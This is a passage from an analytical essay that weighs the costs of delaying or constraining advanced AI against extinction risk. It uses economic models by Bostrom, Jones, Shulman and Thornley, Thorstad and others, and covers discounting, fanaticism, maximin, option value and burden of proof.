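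Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth knowing what each serious moral view implies. That is a good defence of the calculation, and the paper warns that its models do not settle policy. It works less well for the advice to be "swift to harbor", because readers may not notice that the advice rests on a calculation that leaves out future generations.

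Besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people now alive want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström thinks that if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most ordinary people would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%.

Bostrom replies to the point about children that the young care about their elders too. A grandmother may want to delay AGI for her grandchildren's safety, while her grandchildren may want to hurry it so that she lives to see it. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But no similar wish offsets concern for humanity's survival, because extinction would frustrate that concern and an ordinary death would not.

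Spending is a poor guide to how much people value a longer life or a lower risk of extinction, since few have had a real chance to buy either. Defenders of faster AI development note that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, and that birth rates are falling, which suggests that most people care mainly about those already alive. But the same reasoning would suggest that people don't much want to live for centuries, since they spend very little on research into ageing itself.

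Even a modest concern for later generations would allow a much longer delay. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk falling by 20% a year, they could wait about 11 years instead of 3.2, and the risk at launch would drop from 9.8% to 1.7%. With a 50% risk falling by 5% a year, they could wait almost 22 years instead of 8.8, and launch at 16% risk instead of 32%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so waiting much longer reduces it relatively little.

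### If success brings shorter lives or fewer survivors of old age

Raising Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for life expectancy after a successful launch would hardly change the best wait. If people could expect to live for a million years, the best wait in the main example would fall only from 3.2 years to 3.1. A much lower figure would matter more. If remaining life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would grow to 8 years, and in the case where an immediate launch had been best, it would become nearly 12.

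Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose only one person in a hundred gained 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40. The average would be about 54 years, and a launch would pass the now-or-never test at any risk below 25%. Yet 99% of people would risk death and gain nothing. If each extra year in a person's life counted for less than the one before, that limit would be much lower, and giving priority to the worse off would lower it further.

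Other critics object that the models treat superintelligence as almost the only way to a much longer life. Bostrom does test a case in which a medical advance cuts the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it. With a 3% discount rate, the best pauses become only somewhat longer, partly because people are still impatient for the better life that AGI would bring. With a 1.5% rate and a high initial risk, some become very long. But he doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, and his main results assume it does not happen. Someone who thinks ordinary research or specialised AI has a good chance of slowing ageing within a few decades should therefore favour a longer wait than those results suggest.

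## What standard economics says restraint is worth

Bostrom's timing model compares years of life lost with years of life gained. Economists also count what people consume in those years and put a price on risks of death. This lets them ask how much income people should give up to make AI safer and how much danger to accept to become richer.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a device that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average the device saves one of them, and together they have paid $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the size of the cut gives the same figure:

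$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

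If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's income in the United States, where GDP is about $85,000 a person. But the payment protects perhaps forty remaining years of life, and spread over twenty years it would be $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. The $100,000 is also a maximum, since a measure that removes only half the risk is worth $50,000.

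### Growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when people first use it. To find the highest risk worth taking, he compares expected utilities. Utility measures how good a life is, and being dead counts as zero. If U₀ is the utility of a lifetime without advanced AI, U₁ the utility of a lifetime with it, and δ the chance of extinction, people should use it when:

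(1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

δ* = 1 − U₀ ÷ U₁

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so life can keep getting better without limit. Jones also tries two kinds of utility that diminish faster and have a ceiling. In the milder of these, the utility of a year is:

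u = 7 − 1/c

Here *c* is consumption, with today's American average set at 1. Jones chooses the 7 so that an average year of life is worth six years' consumption, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and no amount of consumption would raise it above 7.

To get the utility of a lifetime, Jones adds up the years and gives each one about 2% less weight than the year before, half for the chance of having died and half for impatience. A constant 7 a year then adds up to 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. The 1/c shrinks as consumption grows, so its total is 1 ÷ (0.02 + the growth rate):

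U₀ = 350 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325

U₁ = 350 − 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 ≈ 4.9%

The same method gives Jones's other limits:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (the formula above) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

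In slides from 2025 that summarise the published version, Jones gives slightly different figures: 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for the other two, and 25% if AI also halves the death rate.

A simpler model in the working paper shows why logarithmic utility leads to such a large gamble. People run the AI for as long as they like, gaining 10% growth but facing a 1% chance of extinction each year. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, they should stop when the value of a year of life, which starts at six times a year's consumption, reaches ten times. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With the formula above, it takes 4.5 years, and consumption grows by 57% at a total risk of 4%.

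If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times as much, so they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures, yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the result from running the AI for forty years to never running it.

Halving the death rate has such a large effect because the ceiling on the benefits of consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. In the example, it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises U₁ to about 458. People who already live well gain little from becoming richer but a great deal from living longer. Bostrom also finds that longer lives are the main reason to accept danger.

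The limits also depend on how rich people are. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American, the limit rises from 4.9% to 10%, because growth would still improve that person's life considerably. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept larger gambles. This assumes that the growth would reach them.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

A person can also answer Jones's question by introspection. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he suggests a value of up to 2%.

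Aaronson's 2% is close to Jones's lowest limits, but Aaronson would take the risk for knowledge, not for wealth or longer life. At $10 million a life, a 2% risk of death is equivalent to a cost of $200,000 for every person on Earth. Many people would probably think that too much to pay for the true theory of quantum gravity.

Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it wasn't, though his separate estimate happened to be about the same. He gave the race to build generative AI around a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. One reader of the first post thought that no reasonable estimate of the danger could be below about 30%. If that reader is right, the risk is too high to go ahead by Aaronson's own parameter.

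### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much people should spend on making it safer. If *s* is the share of income they spend, the best amount satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption for the average American at 2023 levels. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

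His full model gives a much higher figure. In the baseline, spending a year's entire GDP on safety would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers it to 0.67%. The figure is higher mainly because safety spending works better in the full model, where spending 1% more lowers the risk by about 0.28% instead of 0.01%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life, and the average result was 8.1% of GDP.

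In a third of the simulations, the right amount was zero. This happens roughly when:

ξ × T × W < 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay, in years of income, to eliminate all the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if spending were a fifth as effective.

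These results are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, while cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The reason seems to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but compares the value of a life with one year's income when he calculates what people give up. If both calculations covered ten years, 15.8% would be the right share for a starting risk of 10%, and the right share for a 1% risk would be zero. The 1.8% would be a share of a single year's income, or about 0.18% a year for a decade.

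Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is closer to the 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey or if money buys more safety than Jones assumes. His more modest suggestion of spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, is much easier to defend, and he thinks it is straightforward to justify. That is about $300 a person, so it is worth spending if it lowers each American's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points.

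### The comparison with Covid

Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP, largely because they limited their activities in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

He admits the comparison is loose. The pandemic was fairly short, and few people think 4% was the ideal amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44%. People could also see Covid deaths rise and fall and adjust their behaviour, whereas nobody can observe whether a year of AI safety spending has lowered the chance of extinction.

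The comparison fits limits on AI better than it fits safety spending in one respect, because most of the 4% was activity that people gave up, as they would during a pause, rather than spending on research. But doctors understood how staying at home prevented infections, while the effect of a pause on AI risk is much less certain.

### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to a list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, at least five in nine would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points:

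Lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

Value at $7 million a life: $1.27 trillion

Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The measures pass the test even with a low value of life, a high discount rate of 7% and only lives in the United States counted. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't rely on future generations.

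The calculation relies on a 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible worlds that all fit the evidence, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five times higher. The measures would still break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, but not by 0.01.

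They are also much more optimistic than Jones about how far spending can reduce the risk. They expect $400 billion, little more than 1% of a year's American GDP, to lower it by 0.1 points. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers it by only 0.25 points. Part of the difference may come from their list of measures, which includes vaccines, better laboratory safety and wastewater monitoring for new diseases. They allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and they don't separately estimate what that money would achieve.

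### Growing out of danger

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can make humanity safer. As Jones summarises their work, people may be in a "time of perils", in which they have dangerous technology but are not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period. In Jones's own formula, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption as consumption rises, which helps explain why richer people would spend more on safety.

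Suppose the dangerous period carries a 1% chance of extinction each year and ends when the world reaches a certain level of wealth. If that takes 30 years, the total risk is 26%. If growth is twice as fast, the period lasts 15 years and the total risk falls to 14%. But if faster growth also doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the total risk over those 15 years is again 26%.

The argument therefore depends on the danger building up over time, people spending their new wealth on safety, and that spending working. These assumptions fit the risk of nuclear war better than the risk of launching superintelligence. If most of the danger comes from the launch itself, launching sooner doesn't shorten anyone's exposure to it and leaves less time for safety research. The argument applies better to faster growth from specialised medical AI or cheaper energy, which a constraint could leave unrestricted.

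### From small risks to extinction

A value of $10 million per life, based on risks of 1 in 10,000, becomes less reliable as the risk grows. It implies that a person should pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk of death and $10 million to avoid certain death, which most people could not afford. Because people have limited money, they will usually pay less per percentage point to remove a large risk than a small one. But if someone else wants to impose the risk, they may demand more per point as it grows, and no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death. The method may therefore overstate what people can pay for safety and understate what AI companies would have to pay them to accept the danger.

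Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as a tenth of the population dying. He notes that many people don't think these are equivalent, which could lower the acceptable risk. A cyclist who buys a helmet expects her children and her country to survive even if the helmet fails, so the price she pays doesn't measure how much she values their survival.

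Even if the value of a statistical life were exactly right, a good case for spending on safety would not justify a pause, because a pause delays both growth and new medicine, while safety research need not delay any benefit of AI. Jones's formula gives the reduction in extinction risk that would make a delay worthwhile. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2% if people launch AI today, and consumption loses value as in the worked example above. If AI brings only faster growth, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the required cut is about 0.6 points, mostly because AI would have saved half a percent of the population from dying during that year.

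At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points is worth $60,000 a person. The $100 billion safety budget would cost about $300 a person, so to be worthwhile, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk roughly two hundred times as much as the safety budget would have to. But if AI brings only growth and the risk is above the 4.9% limit, waiting is better even if the risk never falls, because people would be better off never using the AI.

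Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added a six-month pause to Jones's model. In his example, AI brings 30% growth a year, and the pause lowers the yearly chance of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Most versions of the pause made people slightly worse off because it delayed growth. The pause helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the risk fell to 0.9% or people gave the future more weight.

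This is because the people most willing to gamble would also run the AI for much longer, so even a small cut in the yearly risk would protect them over many years. People whose utility follows the formula above would run it for only about five years, and a 10% cut in the yearly risk would lower their total risk by about half a percentage point. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally. He later found an error in the code he had used to calculate the best length of a pause, and under the corrected calculation a pause is the best choice in some cases.

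Jones leaves open whether slowing down would reduce the risk effectively. That depends partly on what safety research lacks. If it lacks staff and computers, more money can help without delaying anyone's medicine. But if researchers mainly need time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives, more money will achieve little unless something also slows the developers.

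## Future generations and probabilities no one can verify

If the lives of people who might never be born count in full, a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. Bostrom (2003) concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth waiting more than 10 million years for advanced technology.

### Why one percentage point could be worth 10 million years

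Bostrom begins by arguing for settling space quickly. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10²³ possible lives, or more than 10¹³ a second. If computers could run simulated minds, he estimates that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. On these numbers, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

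But a delay removes only a short stretch from a future that could last billions of years, while extinction removes all of it. If every year of that future is equally valuable, and humanity will probably reach it anyway, then roughly:

Longest worthwhile delay = cut in extinction risk × length of the future

0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years

The number of people around each star doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.0000001 percentage points. When only people now alive counted, the required cut was about 0.75 points, assuming AI would end all deaths. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

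This result requires giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. With a discount of 1% a year, the whole future counts as much as about 100 years at full value, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of about one year. Bostrom says his argument can still hold with some discounting, and at 0.001% a year the same cut would justify a delay of about 1,000 years.

The gain in safety also has to last. If companies stop for ten years and then launch the same dangerous system, people get ten more years of life but humanity is no more likely to reach the stars. By this standard, a pause that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a one-percentage-point chance of a permanent pause would cancel a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI. Even a thousand-year ban would be far from permanent, however, since it would remove only a millionth of a billion-year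 future.

### Other dangers during the delay

In Bostrom's formula, lost time is the only downside of waiting, but something other than AI could destroy humanity in the meantime. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that superintelligence would protect humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change.

Binder's model used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If AI would remove all of that risk, a one-year delay must cut the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, a million times more than Bostrom's formula implies. Natural dangers such as asteroids pose a much smaller risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-10,000 chance that they will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century.

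| Whose lives count, and what else threatens them | Cut in AI risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI would end all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Future generations, discounted by 1% a year | About 1 point |
| Future generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk that AI would remove | 0.1 points |
| Future generations, with only natural dangers that AI would remove | 0.0001 points |
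| Future generations, with no other dangers | 0.0000001 points |

For someone who values future generations as much as people alive today, the time lost to a delay hardly matters. The decision depends on whether AI or something else is more likely to end humanity, and on how much a delay changes each probability.

### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, extinction takes nothing from people who would otherwise have been born later, because they never exist to lose anything, but it would still kill everyone alive. Bostrom says that if nobody now alive can expect to enjoy the settlement of other galaxies, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average, a loss he compares in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease.

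An AI pause would change who is born. It would affect where people work and when they meet and have children, so different sperm would fertilise different eggs. After a century or so, almost nobody alive would be someone who would also have existed without the pause. A person-affecting view therefore gives little weight to the effects of AI policy on distant generations, even if humanity survives.

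The view that a choice is wrong only if it makes someone worse off is hard to accept in other cases. Suppose a government buried toxic waste that would poison people in 300 years. A different policy would have led to different people being born, so the people poisoned could not say that the government's choice left them worse off. Most people would still think the government had done something wrong. This is a good reason to give future people some weight, but it doesn't settle whether failing to create happy people is as bad as letting existing people die.

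A compromise is difficult because the numbers are so large. If each of the 10¹⁶ possible future lives in Häggström's example counted only a millionth as much as a life today, together they would still outweigh everyone now alive.

### AI as humanity's successor

An AI that killed everyone could go on to settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all complex life might leave the future empty. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024; not the Barnett who wrote with Scher for MIRI) argues that this difference undermines the usual utilitarian case for delay. If what matters is how many preferences get satisfied, it shouldn't matter whether they belong to humans or machines. AIs would probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not developers had given them human ones.

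Barnett separates three aims: maximizing total well-being, preserving the human species, and serving the interests of people now alive. He thinks a long delay clearly helps only with preserving the species, an aim he doesn't find compelling. The delay may do nothing for total well-being, and it makes living people wait for benefits that he expects to be very large.

Barnett's argument is weaker if the AIs that take over have no experiences. A galaxy of machines that feel nothing would contain no happiness, however many goals they achieved. He accepts that making AI safe could be clearly valuable if it made future minds more likely to be conscious. Conscious AIs might also suffer, or care little about creating happy lives. And an AI that took power by killing 8 billion people seems less likely to care about others than one that people had chosen carefully.

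None of this shows that an AI future would be worse. One critic raised several objections to Barnett but conceded that they did not make a clear and strong case for valuing unaligned AI less.

The case for delay requires only that an AI future be worse on average than a human one. Preventing a one-percentage-point risk of takeover would be worth a delay of 10 million years if the AI future were worthless, 5 million if it were half as valuable as the human one, and 100,000 if it were 99% as valuable. But if it were 101% as valuable, preventing the takeover would reduce the total value. Nobody can estimate this ratio so precisely, so a utilitarian who relies on it could switch from favouring an extremely long delay to favouring none because of a tiny change in a guess.

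Some people welcome the idea of AI succeeding humanity, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that this idea has gained momentum in recent years. Forethought has published an argument for handing difficult decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, because they may be less likely than humans or other AIs to make terrible moral mistakes. Even someone who accepts that argument has a reason to support a delay if developers would use the time to make AIs more reflective.

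*Eigenism* (2026) objects to calculating value by multiplying the number of minds by how well their lives go. By that measure, a vast population of barely happy AIs could be better than human civilisation, which is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* proposes a measure of value that depends on connections between individuals, so a billion copies of one happy mind would add little, and rapidly replacing people with interchangeable AIs would be a loss. This is a reason to prefer human descendants, but it would also shrink Bostrom's largest totals if many of his simulated minds were much alike.

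### If the danger never ends

Thorstad accepts the utilitarian framework and questions the billion-year future. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction. At 20% a century, people have an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected future is worth:

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 centuries

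If someone abolished all the risk in this century but left later risk at 20%, the sum would become:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 centuries

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, abolishing this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. At 2% a century, it also adds one, raising the expected total from 49 centuries to 50. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore adds about 5 years of human existence if the risk is 20%, and 50 years if it is 2%. Believing that the risk is high makes each point of reduction less valuable, contrary to what most people would expect.

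Later centuries might be better than this one, but this adds less to the value of reducing risk than one might hope. If the second century were twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on, eliminating this century's 20% risk would be worth as much as five centuries like this one. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century, with no growth in value, would be worth only 45 such centuries.

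The gains can be much larger if humanity is in a time of perils, with high risk now and low risk later. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add about 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries, the same reduction would add about 0.4 centuries. For a reduction of one percentage point to add Bostrom's 10 million years, the risk after this century would have to fall to roughly one in 10 million per century.

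Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall nearly that far. He finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to support such a large drop. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but natural dangers are a small part of the total. Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six and attributes most of it to human activity.

Commenters on Thorstad's argument reply that constant risk is an assumption, and that 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. If ten planets each faced an independent 20% risk in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million, which is the level Bostrom's figure requires. But a hostile AI or a war could spread between planets, in which case the risks would not be independent.

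Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by taking control of civilisation and managing every later risk. This may be the most important possibility to consider when judging constraints on AI. If a safe superintelligence would protect humanity for a billion years, nearly all future lives depend on humanity surviving its launch. But a pause would protect little beyond the next few generations if people still faced a 20% risk each century after a safe launch.

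Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives a reason to doubt that protection. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. Klotz thinks general intelligence creates dangers of its own, so even an AI with good goals might create new ones. However, one intelligent species is very weak evidence for a general rule, and an AI much better than people at foreseeing dangers might avoid them.

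Even an uncertain future affects the calculation. Suppose a safe launch has only a 1% chance of securing a billion good years and otherwise contributes nothing. Its expected value is 10 million years, so each percentage point of risk means an expected loss of 1% of that, or 100,000 years.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the problem that a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss can outweigh everything else. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million risk to 10¹⁶ future people amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive. A one-in-a-trillion risk would still amount to 10,000 expected deaths. By this reasoning, a medicine certain to save 9,000 patients would have to stay off the market if releasing it added a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

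Häggström notes that with Bostrom's largest population estimates, even a one in 10³⁰ chance of global catastrophe can mean trillions of expected deaths. Nobody could live by such calculations, because everyday acts may carry larger risks. Häggström suspects that crossing a street has a greater than one in 10³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

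In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why the problem is so hard to escape. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

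Every trade looks sensible, yet the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite benefit.
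- A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk. At some point, the dying person could refuse ten times as many years because of a 0.1% lower chance.
- A non-transitive theory allows the second ticket to be better than the first and the third better than the second, without the third being better than the first. It may give no answer to which ticket is best.

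One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose no future could be worth more than 1,000 times the lives of everyone now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then count for at most about 8 million deaths instead of 10 billion. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, happy aliens who lived long ago would use up some of the value below it, so what people should do about AI could depend on how many of them there were. A limit on badness is even harder to defend, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because many others have suffered.

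Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. If each of a million companies ignored an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Applying the threshold to the companies' combined risk avoids this mistake, but someone then has to choose which decisions to group together.

Being unsure which theory is right doesn't help either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who weigh moral theories by expected value, as they would weigh ordinary risks, become reckless if they give a reckless theory any chance of being correct, because the enormous stakes in that theory outweigh those in the others.

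Häggström has come to see arguments about distant generations as "an impractical detour". He thinks the present risk is well above 10%, so people should be alarmed for themselves and their families. That answers the charge of fanaticism if a constraint would also reduce the risk substantially. A treaty that lowers it by one percentage point saves about 80 million expected lives without counting the unborn. But a high total risk doesn't answer the charge when a decision has only a tiny effect. If a small company lowers the risk by one in a billion by waiting six weeks, it saves only 8 expected lives among people now alive, compared with 10 million if 10¹⁶ future people count.

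### Planning for the worst case

Since nobody can verify these probabilities, some people prefer the maximin rule, which doesn't use them. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of launching AI is extinction and the worst outcome of waiting is that people keep dying of disease, waiting is the right choice under maximin. Klotz uses the precautionary principle to defend a similar duty of caution towards AGI, partly for the sake of the AGIs themselves, which might be conscious and able to suffer. He doesn't conclude that AI research should stop.

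But waiting could also end in extinction, for instance through an engineered pandemic that AI would have stopped. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin does not favor either one. Comparing how likely extinction is under each option would break the tie, but that requires the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a general version of this objection, arguing that strong forms of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, because regulation creates risks as well as preventing them. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he still sees a place for maximin when people cannot assign probabilities, one option has a much worse worst case, and avoiding that option does not mean giving up too much. A short safety test could easily meet the last condition, but a ten-year pause might not, because if AI could prevent all deaths, 620 million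 people would die during the pause.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Waiting has a further advantage if people will learn more in the meantime. A company that delays a launch can still launch next year, but if it launches and everyone dies, nobody can reverse the decision. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 820 million expected deaths. Delaying it by a year would lead to at most 62 million deaths. The delay would be expected to save lives overall if researchers had at least a 7.6% chance (62 ÷ 820) of finding the danger during that year and could then fix it quickly. If they would learn nothing, the delay only adds deaths. Counting future generations lowers the required chance, because extinction would then be a greater loss.

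*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recoverable disruption from three permanent outcomes: the collapse of civilisation, the loss of human control, and extinction. Option value is highest for the permanent outcomes. The distinction also matters to Bostrom's argument, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and set progress back by a century would be horrifying but would remove only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The case for preventing such a disaster must rest mainly on the deaths it would cause, unless it makes a permanent catastrophe more likely.

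Option value also supports a reply to Barnett. If nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious or have good lives, people can study the question before deciding whether to hand them the future. An AI takeover might make that decision permanent. Barnett could answer that delay may entrench human control and lose something better, but people who are still in control can change their minds.

Delay is not completely reversible either. It keeps humanity's options open, but it can't be undone for patients who die waiting for a treatment. And if a pause caused a long AI winter, as wolajacy fears, governments might be unable to restart progress when they wanted to.

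### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. The law already treats drug companies this way. AI developers also have the best access to their own systems and profit from releasing them.

A record of safe releases would be very weak proof of safety. If 35 similar systems caused no catastrophe, that would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 8% per release. Showing that the risk was below one in a million would take about 3 million safe releases. Developers would need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to examine a system's goals. Until such methods exist, requiring strict proof of safety amounts to an indefinite ban.

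If regulators may act only after proving that a system would cause extinction, they might not get the evidence in time. A more reasonable rule would require stronger evidence from developers when a failure would be irreversible, and allow them to release other systems unless regulators can show serious harm. Regulators would still have to give reasons to think their constraint would reduce the danger, because a developer's failure to prove that a system is safe does not show that a pause would make it safer.

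### Which constraints this affects

Counting future generations mainly changes the verdict on long delays that bring modest but lasting gains in safety. The table below assumes that AI would end all deaths and remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The second column contains invented figures for how much each constraint reduces the risk from AI.

| Constraint | Cut in AI risk | Cut needed for people now alive | Cut needed if future generations count |
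|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week release test | 0.2 points | 0.09 points | 0.01 points |
| Ten-year pause | 2 points | 7.6 points | 1 point |
| Ten-year pause that achieves little | 0.5 points | 7.6 points | 1 point |

The release test passes whether or not future generations count, so its supporters don't need to appeal to them, and the weak pause fails in both cases. Only the result for the two-point pause depends on whether future generations count, and therefore on the disputes about AI successors, later dangers and fanaticism. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the cut needed when counting only people now alive falls to 1.9 points, and the two-point pause passes without counting future generations.

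A permanent ban on AI is hard to justify by counting future generations, unless AI could never become safe or people could reach a very good future without it. Bostrom's argument also adds little support for limits meant to prevent disasters that would kill many people but not end civilisation. Those limits have to be justified by the number of lives they would save among people who are alive now or will be soon.

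## Whether anyone may impose the risk, and whether anyone may impose the delay

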